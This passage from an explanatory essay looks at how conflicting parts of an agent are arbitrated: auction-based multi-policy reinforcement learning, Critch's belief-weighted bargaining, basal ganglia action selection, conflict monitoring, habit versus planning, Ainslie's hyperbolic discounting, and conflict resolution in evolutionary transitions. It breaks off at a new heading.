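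In a larger test, the learners controlled skills the researchers had trained in advance, such as opening a door or reaching a green or blue goal. When the reward moved from the green goal to the blue one, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing between the same skills. Fewer of its internal settings changed, which suggests it could keep more of what it had learned. Chang and colleagues consider this evidence suggestive because their analysis was not comprehensive.

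Each of these learners selfishly tries to earn money, all of which comes from a single reward, and has no other reason to prefer one goal to another. The experiments are good evidence that auctions can coordinate parts that serve one final aim, but they don't test what happens when an act is good for one part and bad for the others, as A is for the three subagents.

### Bidding on behalf of different aims

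In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) gave the bidders separate aims. In their main test, a robot on a 30-by-30 grid has to feed eight wandering cats, each of which disappears after a fixed time. Each cat has its own policy (a rule for choosing actions), which gains reward if the robot feeds that cat and loses the same amount if the cat disappears. The policies bid to control the robot for a fixed number of steps, and incur penalties proportional to their bids. Without penalties, they all bid too high and the robot performed worse.

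The researchers tested one version in which every bidder pays and another in which only the winner pays. They compared both versions with a single learner and with deep W-learning, in which separate learners compete using estimates of urgency. They also used two Atari games in which each enemy ship had its own policy.

| Method | Cats fed minus cats missed | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
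| Auction, every bidder pays | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Single learner | −14.2 at best | 359 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

The auctions were much better at feeding cats. When more cats appeared, Shabadi and Mallik simply added copies of the trained policy, and the robot still did well with up to 14 cats. The advantage over the single learner in Air Raid is less convincing because the single learner's score varied greatly between runs (standard deviation 1,170).

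The auction may not explain all of the advantage. Most bids in Assault were zero, so chance usually determined which policy took control. The advantage there probably came from letting each policy learn about one target at a time. Shabadi and Mallik also suspect that the single learner struggled because it saw only one frame of the game at a time. They did not test the method Dulberg and colleagues used, which adds up the values that all the parts give each action. Comparing the two methods would show more directly whether bidding helps.

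Their theory addresses the problem that losers care who wins. A policy's incentive to bid depends on its control gain, the difference between how well it expects to do if it wins and if it loses. If all the cats are in one corner, this difference is small, because feeding one cat brings the robot close to the others. Shabadi and Mallik prove that when only the winner pays, the policy with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium without random bidding, provided its lead exceeds the penalty rate and the maximum bid is high enough.

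When every policy pays its bid, whether or not it wins, the policies have to randomise their bids. The policy with the largest control gain then wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₁ is its gain, G₂ is the next largest, and all the others are smaller. With gains of 8 and 4, for example, it wins only three-quarters of the time. Yet the robot fed far more cats when every policy paid, so a theory about single rounds of bidding can't fully explain the results.

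Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that one urgent cat in a corner can draw the robot away from several less urgent cats in the opposite corner, even when feeding the group would bring more reward. The same thing happens with the three subagents after we halve subagent 1's numbers. Subagent 1 has 4.5 at stake and the others have 3 each, so it can outbid either of them alone and do A, although C has the higher total. The researchers hope to include "group urgencies" in later versions, perhaps through majority votes.

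All the cats also count equally by design, so the experiment avoids the problem of comparing utilities. An auction between hunger and ambition would need a common currency. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023) creates one by giving two policies limited budgets and having the higher bidder pay the other. If both begin with five coins and one pays three to choose the next action, it has two coins left and the other has eight. The losing policy can then bid more in later auctions, and the limited budgets prevent either policy from shutting the other out indefinitely.

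This method worked for only two objectives until *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games* (2026) showed how to extend it to more. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) replaces the auction with a scheduler that selects policies at random. The goal in both approaches is to satisfy every objective, so policies that disagree about the next action don't necessarily have incompatible aims.

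### When do priorities really change?

A whole can make a different choice without changing its priorities. In Dulberg's simulation, a module whose quantity is 4 units below target receives a reward of 4² − 3² = 7 when the quantity rises by one unit. If the quantity is only 1 unit below target, the same rise gives a reward of 1. Food therefore influences the agent more when it is hungry than after a meal, although the formula and the weights stay the same. A change in priorities is a lasting change in the weights or in the aims themselves.

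New evidence also often changes a decision without changing the priorities behind it. If the funder extends the deadline by a week, the woman at her desk can go to bed and still care as much about work and sleep as she did before. But she does change her priorities if she learns that she is ill and decides to give her health more weight from now on.

Subagents might also renegotiate their weights if one of them gains a better alternative to the agreement, as subagent 1 did when it could get 2.5 by itself, or if a new subagent arrives and demands a share of control. A subagent might also give up some weight in exchange for information it needs from another. Agreements between a person's present and future selves are harder, because the future self isn't there to negotiate.

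Finally, the whole could revise its parts' aims. This seems harmless when the whole created the part for a limited purpose. For example, Work might start a search for a missing reference. If the application no longer needs that reference, the search should stop without resisting. Revision is harder to justify when the part has an aim that doesn't depend on the whole's purposes. If someone altered Sleep so that it enjoyed exhaustion, Sleep would be better off by its new standard but worse off by its old one. A promise to leave no part worse off therefore offers little protection unless it refers to the part's old standard.

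Some aims also have to change when the ideas behind them change. A child who wants to become a knight may later learn that knights no longer ride into battle. She could join the army, take up riding or give up the aim. She can't tell from this discovery alone which of these would fit what she originally wanted.

### Betting influence on the facts

Parts with different beliefs can agree in advance on how events will change their weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that they must do this if they want a Pareto-optimal policy, which is one that nobody could improve for one party without making it worse for another. Each party judges the policy by its own beliefs. After some observations, its weight is proportional to

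wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations | actions)

where wⱼ is party j's original weight and Pⱼ is the probability it gave to the observations, given the actions taken so far.

Suppose two parties begin with equal weights, and an event happens that one gave a probability of 0.8 and the other gave 0.4. The first party then has twice the weight of the second. After three such events, it has eight times the weight. If the parties always agree on the probabilities, their weights never change, and the policy maximises the fixed weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

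*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If they agree to split the cake equally whatever its colour, each gets 20. If they agree that Alice gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

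A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement. If the weights are fairly equal, it will always divide the cake in half, and if one weight is more than twice the other, it will always give the whole cake to the favoured person. With shifting weights, a red cake changes the ratio from 1:1 to 9:1, so Alice gets all of it.

The proof uses an imaginary coin toss. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the utility each party expects, given its own beliefs. A single agent would maximise the same sum if it thought a hidden coin toss had decided both which party was right about the world and whose aims it should pursue. As the agent learns more, it changes its estimate of how the coin landed, and so changes how much it favours each party's aims.

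Critch acknowledges that mixing facts and values this way is strange. But he suggests that if people work roughly like this, a shift in their priorities might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. Ngo interprets the result as evidence that ideal bargainers would adopt something like prediction markets.

The result is less attractive if we care about actual outcomes. Whatever the colour of the cake, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while sharing the cake gives them 20 each. Someone who thought both colours equally likely would expect the bet to be worth only 15 to each person. Alice and Bob prefer it because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Likewise, Work and Sleep both wanted the woman to have coffee because they disagreed about its effects. Under Critch's rule, if the coffee kept her awake, Work would then have nine times as much weight as Sleep because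 it was right about caffeine, which is a poor reason for her to care less about sleep.

The theorem also assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Parts of one mind might share enough memories and evidence to settle many of their disagreements, and their weights would then change less. Under the rule, a party permanently loses all its weight if it gives zero probability to something that then happens.

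Pareto optimality also does not determine the starting weights. A policy can be Pareto-optimal even if it gives one party all the weight from the start, though the other party would be unlikely to agree to it. Critch notes that the theory still needs to account for what each party could get without an agreement and the possibility that parties will lie about their beliefs or aims. Critch and Russell add that such agreements can work only if the parties still honour them after the bets are settled.

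### Who sets the rule?

In the three-subagent example, choosing a rule amounts to choosing an act, so the subagents would disagree about the rule too. They couldn't settle this by using one of the rules to choose between the rules, because whether they added up the values, multiplied them or took a majority vote, they would end up choosing the rule they had used.

Agreement might be easier if the rule applied to many future decisions. Suppose each subagent expects to be in subagent 1's position a third of the time. A would then give each an average of about 3.7 per decision, compared with 3 from B and 2.7 from C. All three should prefer addition if they can trust one another to report their values honestly. This supports Ngo's idea of bargaining over procedures. But a subagent that never expects to have the most at stake would still object.

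In the experiments, people set the rules. Shabadi and Mallik chose the penalty, the maximum bid and how long the winner kept control, and they judged the results by the total score. *AI Mediators* (2026) describes mediators that promote fairness, efficiency or welfare by shaping the rules for self-interested agents. These goals can conflict. For example, the outcome with the highest total value may not be the one with the most equal distribution, so a mediator would have to decide which matters more.

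An auction doesn't need aims of its own. It compares bids and gives control to the highest bidder, and we can predict this from its rules without the intentional stance. A random scheduler doesn't need to compare bids at all. Arbitration therefore doesn't require an arbiter that wants anything. If it did, we would also have to explain how the whole settles conflicts between the arbiter and the other parts, and adding another arbiter would only repeat the problem.

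The whole can have aims even if the procedure has none, as the simulated countries did under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting. An arbiter with aims is more useful for deliberately changing the rule, because someone has to judge that the old rule works badly. But natural selection can change a rule without this judgement, because animals whose brains settle conflicts badly tend to leave fewer descendants.

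## How do human and animal minds choose between competing drives?

A thirsty animal that hears a predator must use the circuits it inherited to decide quickly whether to drink or flee. Its legs can't carry it towards the water and away from the noise at the same time. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, call this a selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems compete for a limited resource. They propose that vertebrates solve much of this problem with the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain.

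### Taking the brake off one action

Redgrave and colleagues imagine an animal that can only feed, drink or escape. Each activity has a salience, or urgency, which depends partly on the surroundings (is there food in sight?) and partly on the animal's own state (how much energy does it have left?). The animal should do whatever is most urgent. But if it ate until it was slightly more thirsty than hungry, then drank until it was slightly more hungry than thirsty, it would spend the day walking between food and water. A good selection mechanism therefore gives some extra support to whatever the animal is already doing. It should also select the most urgent activity fully, even when its lead is small, and keep the systems behind the other activities from interfering with the animal's movements.

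Competing systems could select a winner without a central switch if each inhibited all the others, but n systems would need n(n − 1) connections. A central switch needs only 2n, one to and one from each system. For ten systems, that is 20 connections instead of 90. Adding an eleventh would take 2 more connections with a switch and 20 more without one.

The proposed switch works like a set of brakes that are normally on. Neurons in the output structures of the basal ganglia fire constantly, about 60 times a second in primates, and inhibit the neurons they reach. Each system sends its command towards the muscles and a copy to the basal ganglia. The command cannot take effect until the basal ganglia release the brake.

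The 1999 paper did not specify how the basal ganglia select among competing requests. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published a mathematical model of this in 2001, and Humphries and Gurney look back on it in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*. In the model, each request acts through the striatum to weaken the brake on its own action, and through the subthalamic nucleus to strengthen the brakes on all actions. An action goes ahead if the weakening of its brake sufficiently outweighs the strengthening.

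In an invented example, each action has a brake that starts at 60. The brake rises by 20 times the sum of all the requests and falls by 100 times the request for its own action. The action can go ahead once its brake is below 30. The animal is feeding when it hears a noise.

| Action | Request before noise | Brake before noise | Request after noise | Brake after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 0.6 | 22 | 0.6 | 38 |
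| Drink | 0.4 | 42 | 0.4 | 58 |
| Escape | 0.1 | 72 | 0.9 | 8 |

The animal stops feeding when it hears the noise, though it is just as hungry, because the request to escape strengthens the brake on everything else. But many weak requests could also add up and stop all action. If ten more requests of 0.1 had arrived before the noise, the brake on feeding would have risen from 22 to 42. Humphries and Gurney explain that a feedback loop in the model prevents this by turning down the subthalamic nucleus as its total input grows.

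Salience has the role that bids had in the auctions, except that the winner doesn't pay. It also has to put hunger and fear on a common scale. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the overall intensity of neural firing could serve as that scale, and that evolution and learning determine how strongly each need counts. This would explain why a faint sign of danger can interrupt a hungry animal's meal. But a scale that helped the animal's ancestors survive might not measure how much each need matters to the animal.

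Researchers can test the idea of a brake by interfering with it. When a drug keeps the brake off in part of a rat's brain, the rat seems unable to resist turning towards and trying to bite anything that touches its whiskers. Unlike a normal rat, it doesn't get used to the touch. Yet it still coordinates its head and mouth well, so the basal ganglia seem to permit this movement without working out its details. If the brake can't come off, the animal barely moves unless something especially striking happens. Difficulty in releasing the brake may help explain why people with Parkinson's disease find it hard to start moving.

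### Choosing an action or setting its speed

In the standard account, the basal ganglia have a direct, or "Go", pathway that promotes movement and an indirect, or "No-Go", pathway that prevents it. Graybiel (2025), in *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia*, explains why this account needs revising. Experiments in mice show that both pathways can be active at once. The brain could still be selecting a movement in this case, because one pathway could release the intended movement while the other held back competing ones. But researchers have also found a second pair of pathways, which act on the neurons that produce dopamine. In this pair, stimulating the direct pathway reduces movement and stimulating the indirect pathway increases it, the opposite of the first pair's effects. Graybiel suggests that the second pair may keep the first in balance.

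Other researchers think the basal ganglia mainly control how vigorously an animal moves. *Identifying control ensembles for information processing within the cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic circuit* describes experiments in which stimulating the two familiar pathways made mice move faster or slower towards a goal. Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, recorded from one of the output structures while rats ran on a treadmill and pressed levers. The firing of many neurons rose or fell steadily with the animal's position or speed, and adjusted to the range of movement in each task, which a simple switch wouldn't need to do.

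Selecting an action and setting its speed may not be entirely separate processes. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, a study of a robot, lets the brake on a command be partly released. The command is multiplied by 1 minus the ratio of the brake's strength to its resting strength. In the example above, the command to escape would get through at 1 − 8/60, or 87 per cent of its strength. The command to feed would also get through, at 37 per cent, so a real animal would need larger differences between the brakes.

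*Turning decisions into actions* describes a theory in which possible actions compete in the motor areas of the cortex instead, and the basal ganglia supply a growing urgency that forces a commitment. Redgrave and colleagues never claimed that all selection happens in the basal ganglia, and they called their proposals "broad-brush". In either theory, one action can win without any part of the brain having to understand what every competing action is for.

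### How does the brain notice a conflict?

Sometimes the strongest response is the wrong one. In the Stroop task, people have to name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. They are slower when the word "red" appears in green ink than when the word and the ink match, because reading is so automatic that it interferes with naming the colour. They need extra control in such cases. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) point out in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* that a theory that doesn't explain what triggers this control leaves a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in.

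One theory is that the brain measures conflict directly. When someone tries to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, reading activates the response "red" and the ink activates "green". Conflict is high when both responses are active together. The simplest measure is the product of the two activities, which is 0.09 if they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 if both are 0.5. In this theory, a high value causes other parts of the brain to shift attention from the word to the colour. Neither the measurement nor the shift requires any understanding of colours or words.

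The theory explains why people show less interference when mismatched words are common, and why they tend to slow down after an error. *When conflict influences liking* describes a related effect, in which interference is smaller just after a mismatched trial. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that the monitor is in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Several brain-imaging studies had found more activity there when the word and the ink did not match.

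But activity in a region doesn't show that the task depends on it. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) reports on 176 patients with damage to particular parts of the brain. Poor performance on the Stroop task was associated with damage towards the side of the left frontal lobe, and there was no evidence that performance depended on the anterior cingulate. A statistical model based on damage to the left frontal region fitted the results better than one based on damage to the cingulate, and adding the cingulate to the frontal model made it worse. The patients' injuries varied enough to reveal an effect of cingulate damage, because another task, listing words that begin with S, did depend on that part of the brain.

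This is strong evidence that people can do the Stroop task without the anterior cingulate, but weaker evidence against a monitor that adjusts control from one word to the next. All 112 words in the test were mismatched, so someone who kept control high throughout would have had little need to adjust it. The score was the number of colours a patient named in two minutes. Cipolotti and colleagues reply that damage to a region with either role should have lowered that score.

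They also argue that the idea of a conflict monitor is circular. Whether two responses conflict depends on the person's goal, so the monitor would already need the information that the controller is supposed to work out. But Botvinick's monitor only has to detect that two incompatible responses are active, so it avoids the serious problem that would arise if it had to identify the right one. Evolution or learning could have connected that signal to greater effort because the connection usually helps. What the anterior cingulate detects is still disputed. According to *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, it might respond to the time spent on a task or the likelihood of an error instead of conflict.

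### When habit and planning disagree

The brain also has more than one way to work out what an action is worth. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* describes a habitual system, which stores the value an action has had in the past, and a goal-directed system, which uses a model of the world to work out where the action will lead. The goal-directed system takes more computation but adapts faster. If the bridge on someone's usual way home closes, she can plan another route as soon as she hears about it, but her habitual system will still give the old route a high value.

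*Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* describes a theory in which the planning and habitual systems each have influence in proportion to how reliable their recent predictions have been. The planning system predicts what situation will follow an action. If it gave a probability of 0.9 to what then happens, its error is 0.1. The habitual system predicts reward, so its error is the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got plus the value of the next situation. The brain estimates each system's reliability from its history of errors, then combines the two systems' values, weighted by reliability.

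Suppose habit gives the bridge a value of 8 and the other route a value of 5, while the planner gives them 2 and 6. If the planner has a weight of 0.2 and habit has 0.8, the bridge scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 and the other route scores 5.2, so the person takes the bridge. If the planner's weight is 0.7 instead, the scores are 3.8 and 5.7, and she takes the other route.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) tested this theory in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-Free Learning*. People in a brain scanner made two choices in a row to reach tokens of different colours. Sometimes every colour was worth something, and sometimes only one was. The second condition favoured planning because the valuable colour kept changing. The researchers also varied how predictable the task was, by giving the two possible results of a choice odds of either 90 to 10 or 50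 to 50. The even odds made the planner's predictions less reliable.

Activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked the reliability of the planning and habit systems and how the two compared. When planning had more influence, these regions were also less strongly coupled to areas involved in habitual values. Lee and colleagues suggest that the brain may give control to planning by suppressing habit, though this evidence is only correlational. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019) again found reliability signals in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, but also showed that reliability isn't the only influence. People tended to plan more as the task became more complex, but fell back on habit when it was both complex and unpredictable.

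Researchers have since applied the idea to other pairs of systems. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* found that people relied more on whichever was the better guide, their own experience or watching someone else, though some did this more than others. It is unclear how the brain measures reliability. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, a study of monkeys, compared four possible measures, including the value of the chosen option.

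Habit and planning both predict reward, so a conflict between them is a conflict of beliefs, and it makes sense to give more weight to the better predictor. But that method can't settle a conflict between hunger and fear, because even accurate predictions of what each act will lead to don't determine which result matters more.

### Bargaining with later selves

Some conflicts are between what a person wants now and what the same person will want later. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that these arise from the way we discount delayed rewards. Experiments with people and animals often fit a hyperbola, a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. In a simple version,

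value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose the woman has sent off her application and now stays up late watching a television series. Another episode is worth 55 to her tonight, and being rested will be worth 100 to her tomorrow. Tonight, that rest is worth only 100/2 = 50, so she watches the episode. Five days earlier, the episode would have been worth 55/6 = 9.2 and the rest 100/7 = 14.3, so she would have planned to go to bed. She changes her mind a little over five hours before the episode starts.

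If she instead discounted by half for each day of delay, she would never change her mind. The episode would lead by 55 to 50 tonight and by 1.72 to 1.56 five days earlier. With a hyperbolic curve, her earlier and later selves can disagree even though they use the same formula and know the same facts.

The earlier self could tie the later one's hands, for example by cancelling her subscription. But Ainslie thinks that willpower usually works in another way, by treating each choice as one of a series. If she faces the same choice five times, five days apart, and treats them as one policy, then watching every time is worth

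55 × (1 + 1/6 + 1/11 + 1/16 + 1/21) = 75.2

and going to bed every time is worth

100 × (1/2 + 1/7 + 1/12 + 1/17 + 1/22) = 83.0

She now prefers to go to bed, even with the first episode about to start. Only the first choice is close enough for the temptation to win. She already prefers going to bed in the other four, and together those preferences outweigh the temptation in the first.

She would still like to make an exception, because watching tonight and going to bed on the other four nights gets her 88.0, which is better than keeping the rule. Every later self will face the same temptation on its own night. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would do best to cheat once while the others go on cooperating. She holds back because she expects that if she gives in tonight, she will probably give in next time too.

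Giving in tonight gains her 5, but if she watches on all the later nights instead of resting, she loses 12.8 as she values it tonight. So resting tonight is worthwhile only if she expects it to make the later nights of rest at least 39 percentage points more likely. If tonight's choice won't affect whether she keeps the rule later, she has no reason to keep it now.

Her rule can hold without a separate "will" that is stronger than her desire to watch. Each night's self keeps the rule out of self-interest, because a lapse would reduce what it can expect from later selves. This arrangement also explains why a clear rule such as "no episodes after eleven" may work better than "don't stay up too late", since it is harder to break a clear rule while pretending to have kept it. But a person who relies on such rules can become rigid, because even a harmless exception might seem to threaten the whole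 arrangement.

One objection is that tonight's choice may only be evidence about later choices, without affecting them. If her character already determines how she will behave for the next month, she might as well enjoy the episode. Ainslie's account works better if later selves look back at what she did. Tonight's choice then also affects later ones, because if next week's self has seen her give in, she will have less confidence in the rule and so less reason to keep it.

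Some experimental evidence supports the arithmetic. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) found that rats were more willing to wait for a larger reward when a single choice determined a series of three rewards instead of one. But the experimenters bundled the rewards, and the rats couldn't make exceptions. The result shows that a series can change a preference, as the formula predicts, but not that people hold a series together by predicting their own behaviour.

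### Is consciousness for settling conflicts?

So far, nothing in these mechanisms obviously requires consciousness. Two proposals hold that consciousness exists at least partly because it helps with arbitration.

In *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker starts from the fact that an animal has to decide jointly which need to serve, which target to go for and which action to take. If it made these choices separately, it might decide to drink, turn to a piece of fruit and start running. Whether thirst should win depends partly on how near the water is, and the best target depends on what the animal can do from where it stands. Merker argues that the upper brainstem brings needs, targets and actions together in a simulated world centred on the body, and that this arrangement is the basis of consciousness.

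If Merker is right, an animal could be conscious without a cortex. Redgrave and colleagues report that rats missing most of their forebrain still feed, groom, mate, turn towards things and defend themselves. Merker spent a week with families whose children had been born with almost no cortex. He describes the children as awake and responsive, and reports that they smiled, laughed and preferred particular people and music.

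These observations show that the brainstem can organise more behaviour than many people would expect, but they are less conclusive about experience. Someone who thinks that feeling requires a cortex could accept that the children smile and still deny that they feel pleasure, though their behaviour seems a good reason to treat them as if they do. Some of the children also had remnants of cortex, which Merker thinks probably did little. Even if Merker is right about what the brainstem does, he still has to explain why combining needs, targets and actions should feel like anything, since a robot could presumably combine them too.

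Ezequiel Morsella and colleagues (2016) make a narrower proposal in *Homing in on Consciousness in the Nervous System*. They think we notice a conflict when it involves competing commands to the skeletal muscles, the ones we can move at will, as when we hold our breath underwater or carry a dish that is too hot. Many other conflicts never reach consciousness. Our pupils adjust to competing signals without our noticing, and when a ventriloquist speaks while a puppet's lips move, we hear the voice coming from the puppet. In their view, consciousness lets different systems influence the skeletal muscles together, but it doesn't choose between the systems or even represent that they conflict.

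The theory fits the examples well and makes a testable prediction. In earlier work, Morsella and his colleagues found that people who prepared two incompatible movements while keeping still reported a stronger feeling of conflict than people who prepared compatible ones. The comparison is useful because nobody was moving, but it relies on people's reports, so it can only detect conflicts that people notice.

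People can also settle conflicting commands to their muscles without being aware of the conflict. Dehaene and colleagues (1998), in *Imaging Unconscious Semantic Priming*, asked people to press a button with one hand if a number was greater than five and with the other hand if it was smaller. Just before each number, another flashed up too briefly for them to notice. When the hidden number called for the other hand, people responded more slowly, and the part of the brain that controls that hand became active. Morsella could reply that the hidden command was too weak to need consciousness. That is reasonable, but he would then have to specify how strong a conflict must be before consciousness is needed, without using people's awareness of the conflict as the measure.

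The evidence therefore supports a link between consciousness and some difficult conflicts, particularly those that last long enough for us to report them, but it doesn't establish that consciousness resolves them. A conflict might become conscious because it is strong and prolonged, while the circuits that settle weaker conflicts settle it too.

### A spokesman for the parts

People still talk as if one self made all their decisions. The woman says "I decided to go to bed", and doesn't mention her brainstem or next week's self. In *Speaking for Our Selves* (1989), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and Daniel Dennett suggest that this self is like a head of state. A country's many people and institutions have different aims, but the country needs someone to represent it to others. Its president speaks for it without having made most of its decisions, and came to office through its own workings.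 In the same way, a mind's parts may produce a "Head of Mind" that speaks for them all.

Humphrey and Dennett developed this idea to make sense of multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several selves that take turns in control. If a mind usually produces one spokesman, extreme stress in childhood might lead it to produce more than one. They met patients and therapists and took the condition seriously, but recognised that therapists might encourage patients to develop new selves. The theory allows for this, because other people's expectations may help shape an ordinary self too.

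A spokesman can still influence what gets decided. A president who promises something in public makes it harder for the government to do otherwise. Likewise, if the woman tells her friends that she goes to bed early, staying up would hurt her reputation as well as leave her short of sleep. It would also be harder for tonight's self to treat the lapse as an exception. But the spokesman might misreport why she went to bed, just as a president might not know how an agreement came about. Her explanation is therefore better evidence of how she sees herself than of which parts prevailed.

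### Which parts deserve to be called agents?

*Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, an essay on the website Edge, calls the brain a representative democracy of parties that all believe they know how to solve the problem. Members of a real parliament have aims whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so, but for parts of a brain, we have to ask whether treating them as agents predicts anything.

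Many of the parts that help a mind choose between drives are not agents. A channel through the basal ganglia carries a request, and we can predict its effects from the strength of the signal. The channel does nothing to improve its chances of winning, so saying that it "wants" to win adds nothing to the prediction. Botvinick's monitor multiplies two numbers. Calling either of them an agent is no more useful than saying that the lectern in Dennett's example wants to stay where it is.

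The systems that produce the requests have a better claim to being agents. A hungry rat will run, climb or press a lever for food, and will try something else if its usual route is blocked. We can predict this by supposing that the rat wants food. This shows that the rat is an agent, but the feeding system inside it qualifies only if that system itself adapts its methods to get food. If other parts of the brain do all the learning and planning, and hunger only changes what they value at the moment, then hunger is closer to a setting than to a subagent. The planning system seems to qualify, because it uses information to work out how to get what it values. Yet habit and planning usually serve the same ends, so even if both are agents, they are a poor example of agents with conflicting aims.

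Ainslie's successive selves perhaps have the strongest claim to being agents. In an experiment he published in 1974, some pigeons learned to peck a key that prevented a tempting small reward from becoming available, which left them with a larger one later. A person does something similar when she puts her alarm clock across the room. This is hard to explain without supposing that her evening self expects her morning self to want something different and acts to stop it. These selves show that one body can contain agents with conflicting aims. But each self is the whole person at a different time, so they don't show that the agents correspond to separate circuits in the brain.

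## How have conflicting parts become single organisms?

The successive selves in Ainslie's theory share a body from the start. How that body became a single organism is a separate puzzle, because its trillions of cells descend from cells that lived and reproduced alone.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these changes major transitions in evolution. By their definition, quoted in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, units that could reproduce independently before the transition can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole after it. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, single cells formed bodies, and solitary insects formed colonies with queens and workers. A liver cell can still divide, but its lineage normally ends when the body dies.

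Biologists say that parts of a whole are in conflict when natural selection favours different outcomes for the genes in each part. A gene doesn't have an aim in the way a hungry rat does, which tries another route to food when the usual one is blocked. But selection over many generations leaves genes that act much as if each were trying to spread, so parts can undermine a whole even if they are too simple to be subagents.

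### A lineage that outgrows its neighbours

Suppose 1 per cent of the cells in a tissue carry a mutation that lets them leave 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the others, perhaps because they keep dividing when their neighbours stop. The ratio of mutants to normal cells grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 50 generations it rises from 1:99 to about 117:99, so the mutants make up 54 per cent of the tissue. After 100 generations they make up more than 99 per cent, and the calculation is the same whether or not the tissue still works.

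Most animals begin life as a single cell, which stops mutant cells that outgrow their neighbours from building up over many lifetimes. If each offspring instead grew from 100 random cells of a parent in which 1 per cent were mutants, about 63 per cent of the offspring would start with at least one mutant, which could then outgrow the normal cells around it. If each offspring grows from one random cell, 99 per cent have no mutants and 1 per cent consist entirely of mutants. The all-mutant offspring have no normal cells to outgrow and suffer all the harm themselves, so selection between bodies can remove the mutation.

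A single-cell start also means that the cells of a young body are genetically identical. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains why this matters with a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Selection favours helping relatives instead of reproducing when

b × r(relatives) > c × r(own offspring)

where b is the number of extra relatives the help produces, c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and r is relatedness, which is roughly the chance of sharing a given gene through common descent. Within a clone, both values of r are 1. A cell that gives up reproducing therefore spreads its genes as long as the body gains more descendants than the cell loses. Skin cells and egg cells do compete for the body's resources, but Bourke calls this a trade-off and not a conflict, because the same division of resources is best for the genes in both.

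The cells don't stay identical, because each division can introduce new mutations, some of which cause cancer. Early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm. A selfish mutation in the liver can then kill the animal but can't get into its offspring. Such mutations die with the animal, with rare exceptions such as a cancer that spreads from dog to dog. Bourke describes a hypothesis by Reeve and Jeanne about why the other cells would give up reproducing. Suppose one cell lineage has no mutations and two others have one mutation each. Each mutant lineage differs by one mutation from the unmutated lineage and by two from the other mutant. If a mutant lineage can't reproduce, it therefore does best genetically when the unmutated one does.

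### Policing among workers

Members of an insect colony are relatives but not clones, so their interests conflict more. In ants, bees and wasps, workers that have never mated can often lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. The table shows a worker's relatedness to the males she might help to raise. The last column assumes that the queen mated with ten unrelated males who fathered equal numbers of workers.

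| Male | Queen mated once | Queen mated with ten males |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own son | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son | 0.375 | 0.15 |

In the last column, each worker's genes do best if she lays eggs herself and stops the other workers from doing so. Biologists call stopping other workers from reproducing "worker policing". If all the workers are good at it, almost all the males will be the queen's sons. This isn't the best outcome for any worker's genes, but it is better for them than if she raised other workers' sons. Policing doesn't require any worker to act for the good of the colony, and according to Bourke it may help a colony grow larger and more specialised, because the colony wastes less on internal fights.

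Boomsma and Bourke disagree about how much conflict there was when such colonies first evolved. Boomsma argues that there was very little, because the colonies began with a queen who only ever had one mate. A daughter was then as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring (0.5 on average), so selection would favour staying if she was even slightly better at raising siblings than offspring. Bourke accepts this, but points out that a daughter who stayed might also mate and replace her mother as queen. The daughter's relatedness to the colony's young would stay at 0.5, since they would be her offspring instead of her siblings, but her mother's would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, since they would be her grandchildren instead of her offspring. Boomsma would reply that the first colonies were closed to outside mates, but Bourke doubts that anyone has established this. If Bourke is right,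 parts that all gain by joining a whole can still be in conflict over which of them controls it.

### The parliament of genes

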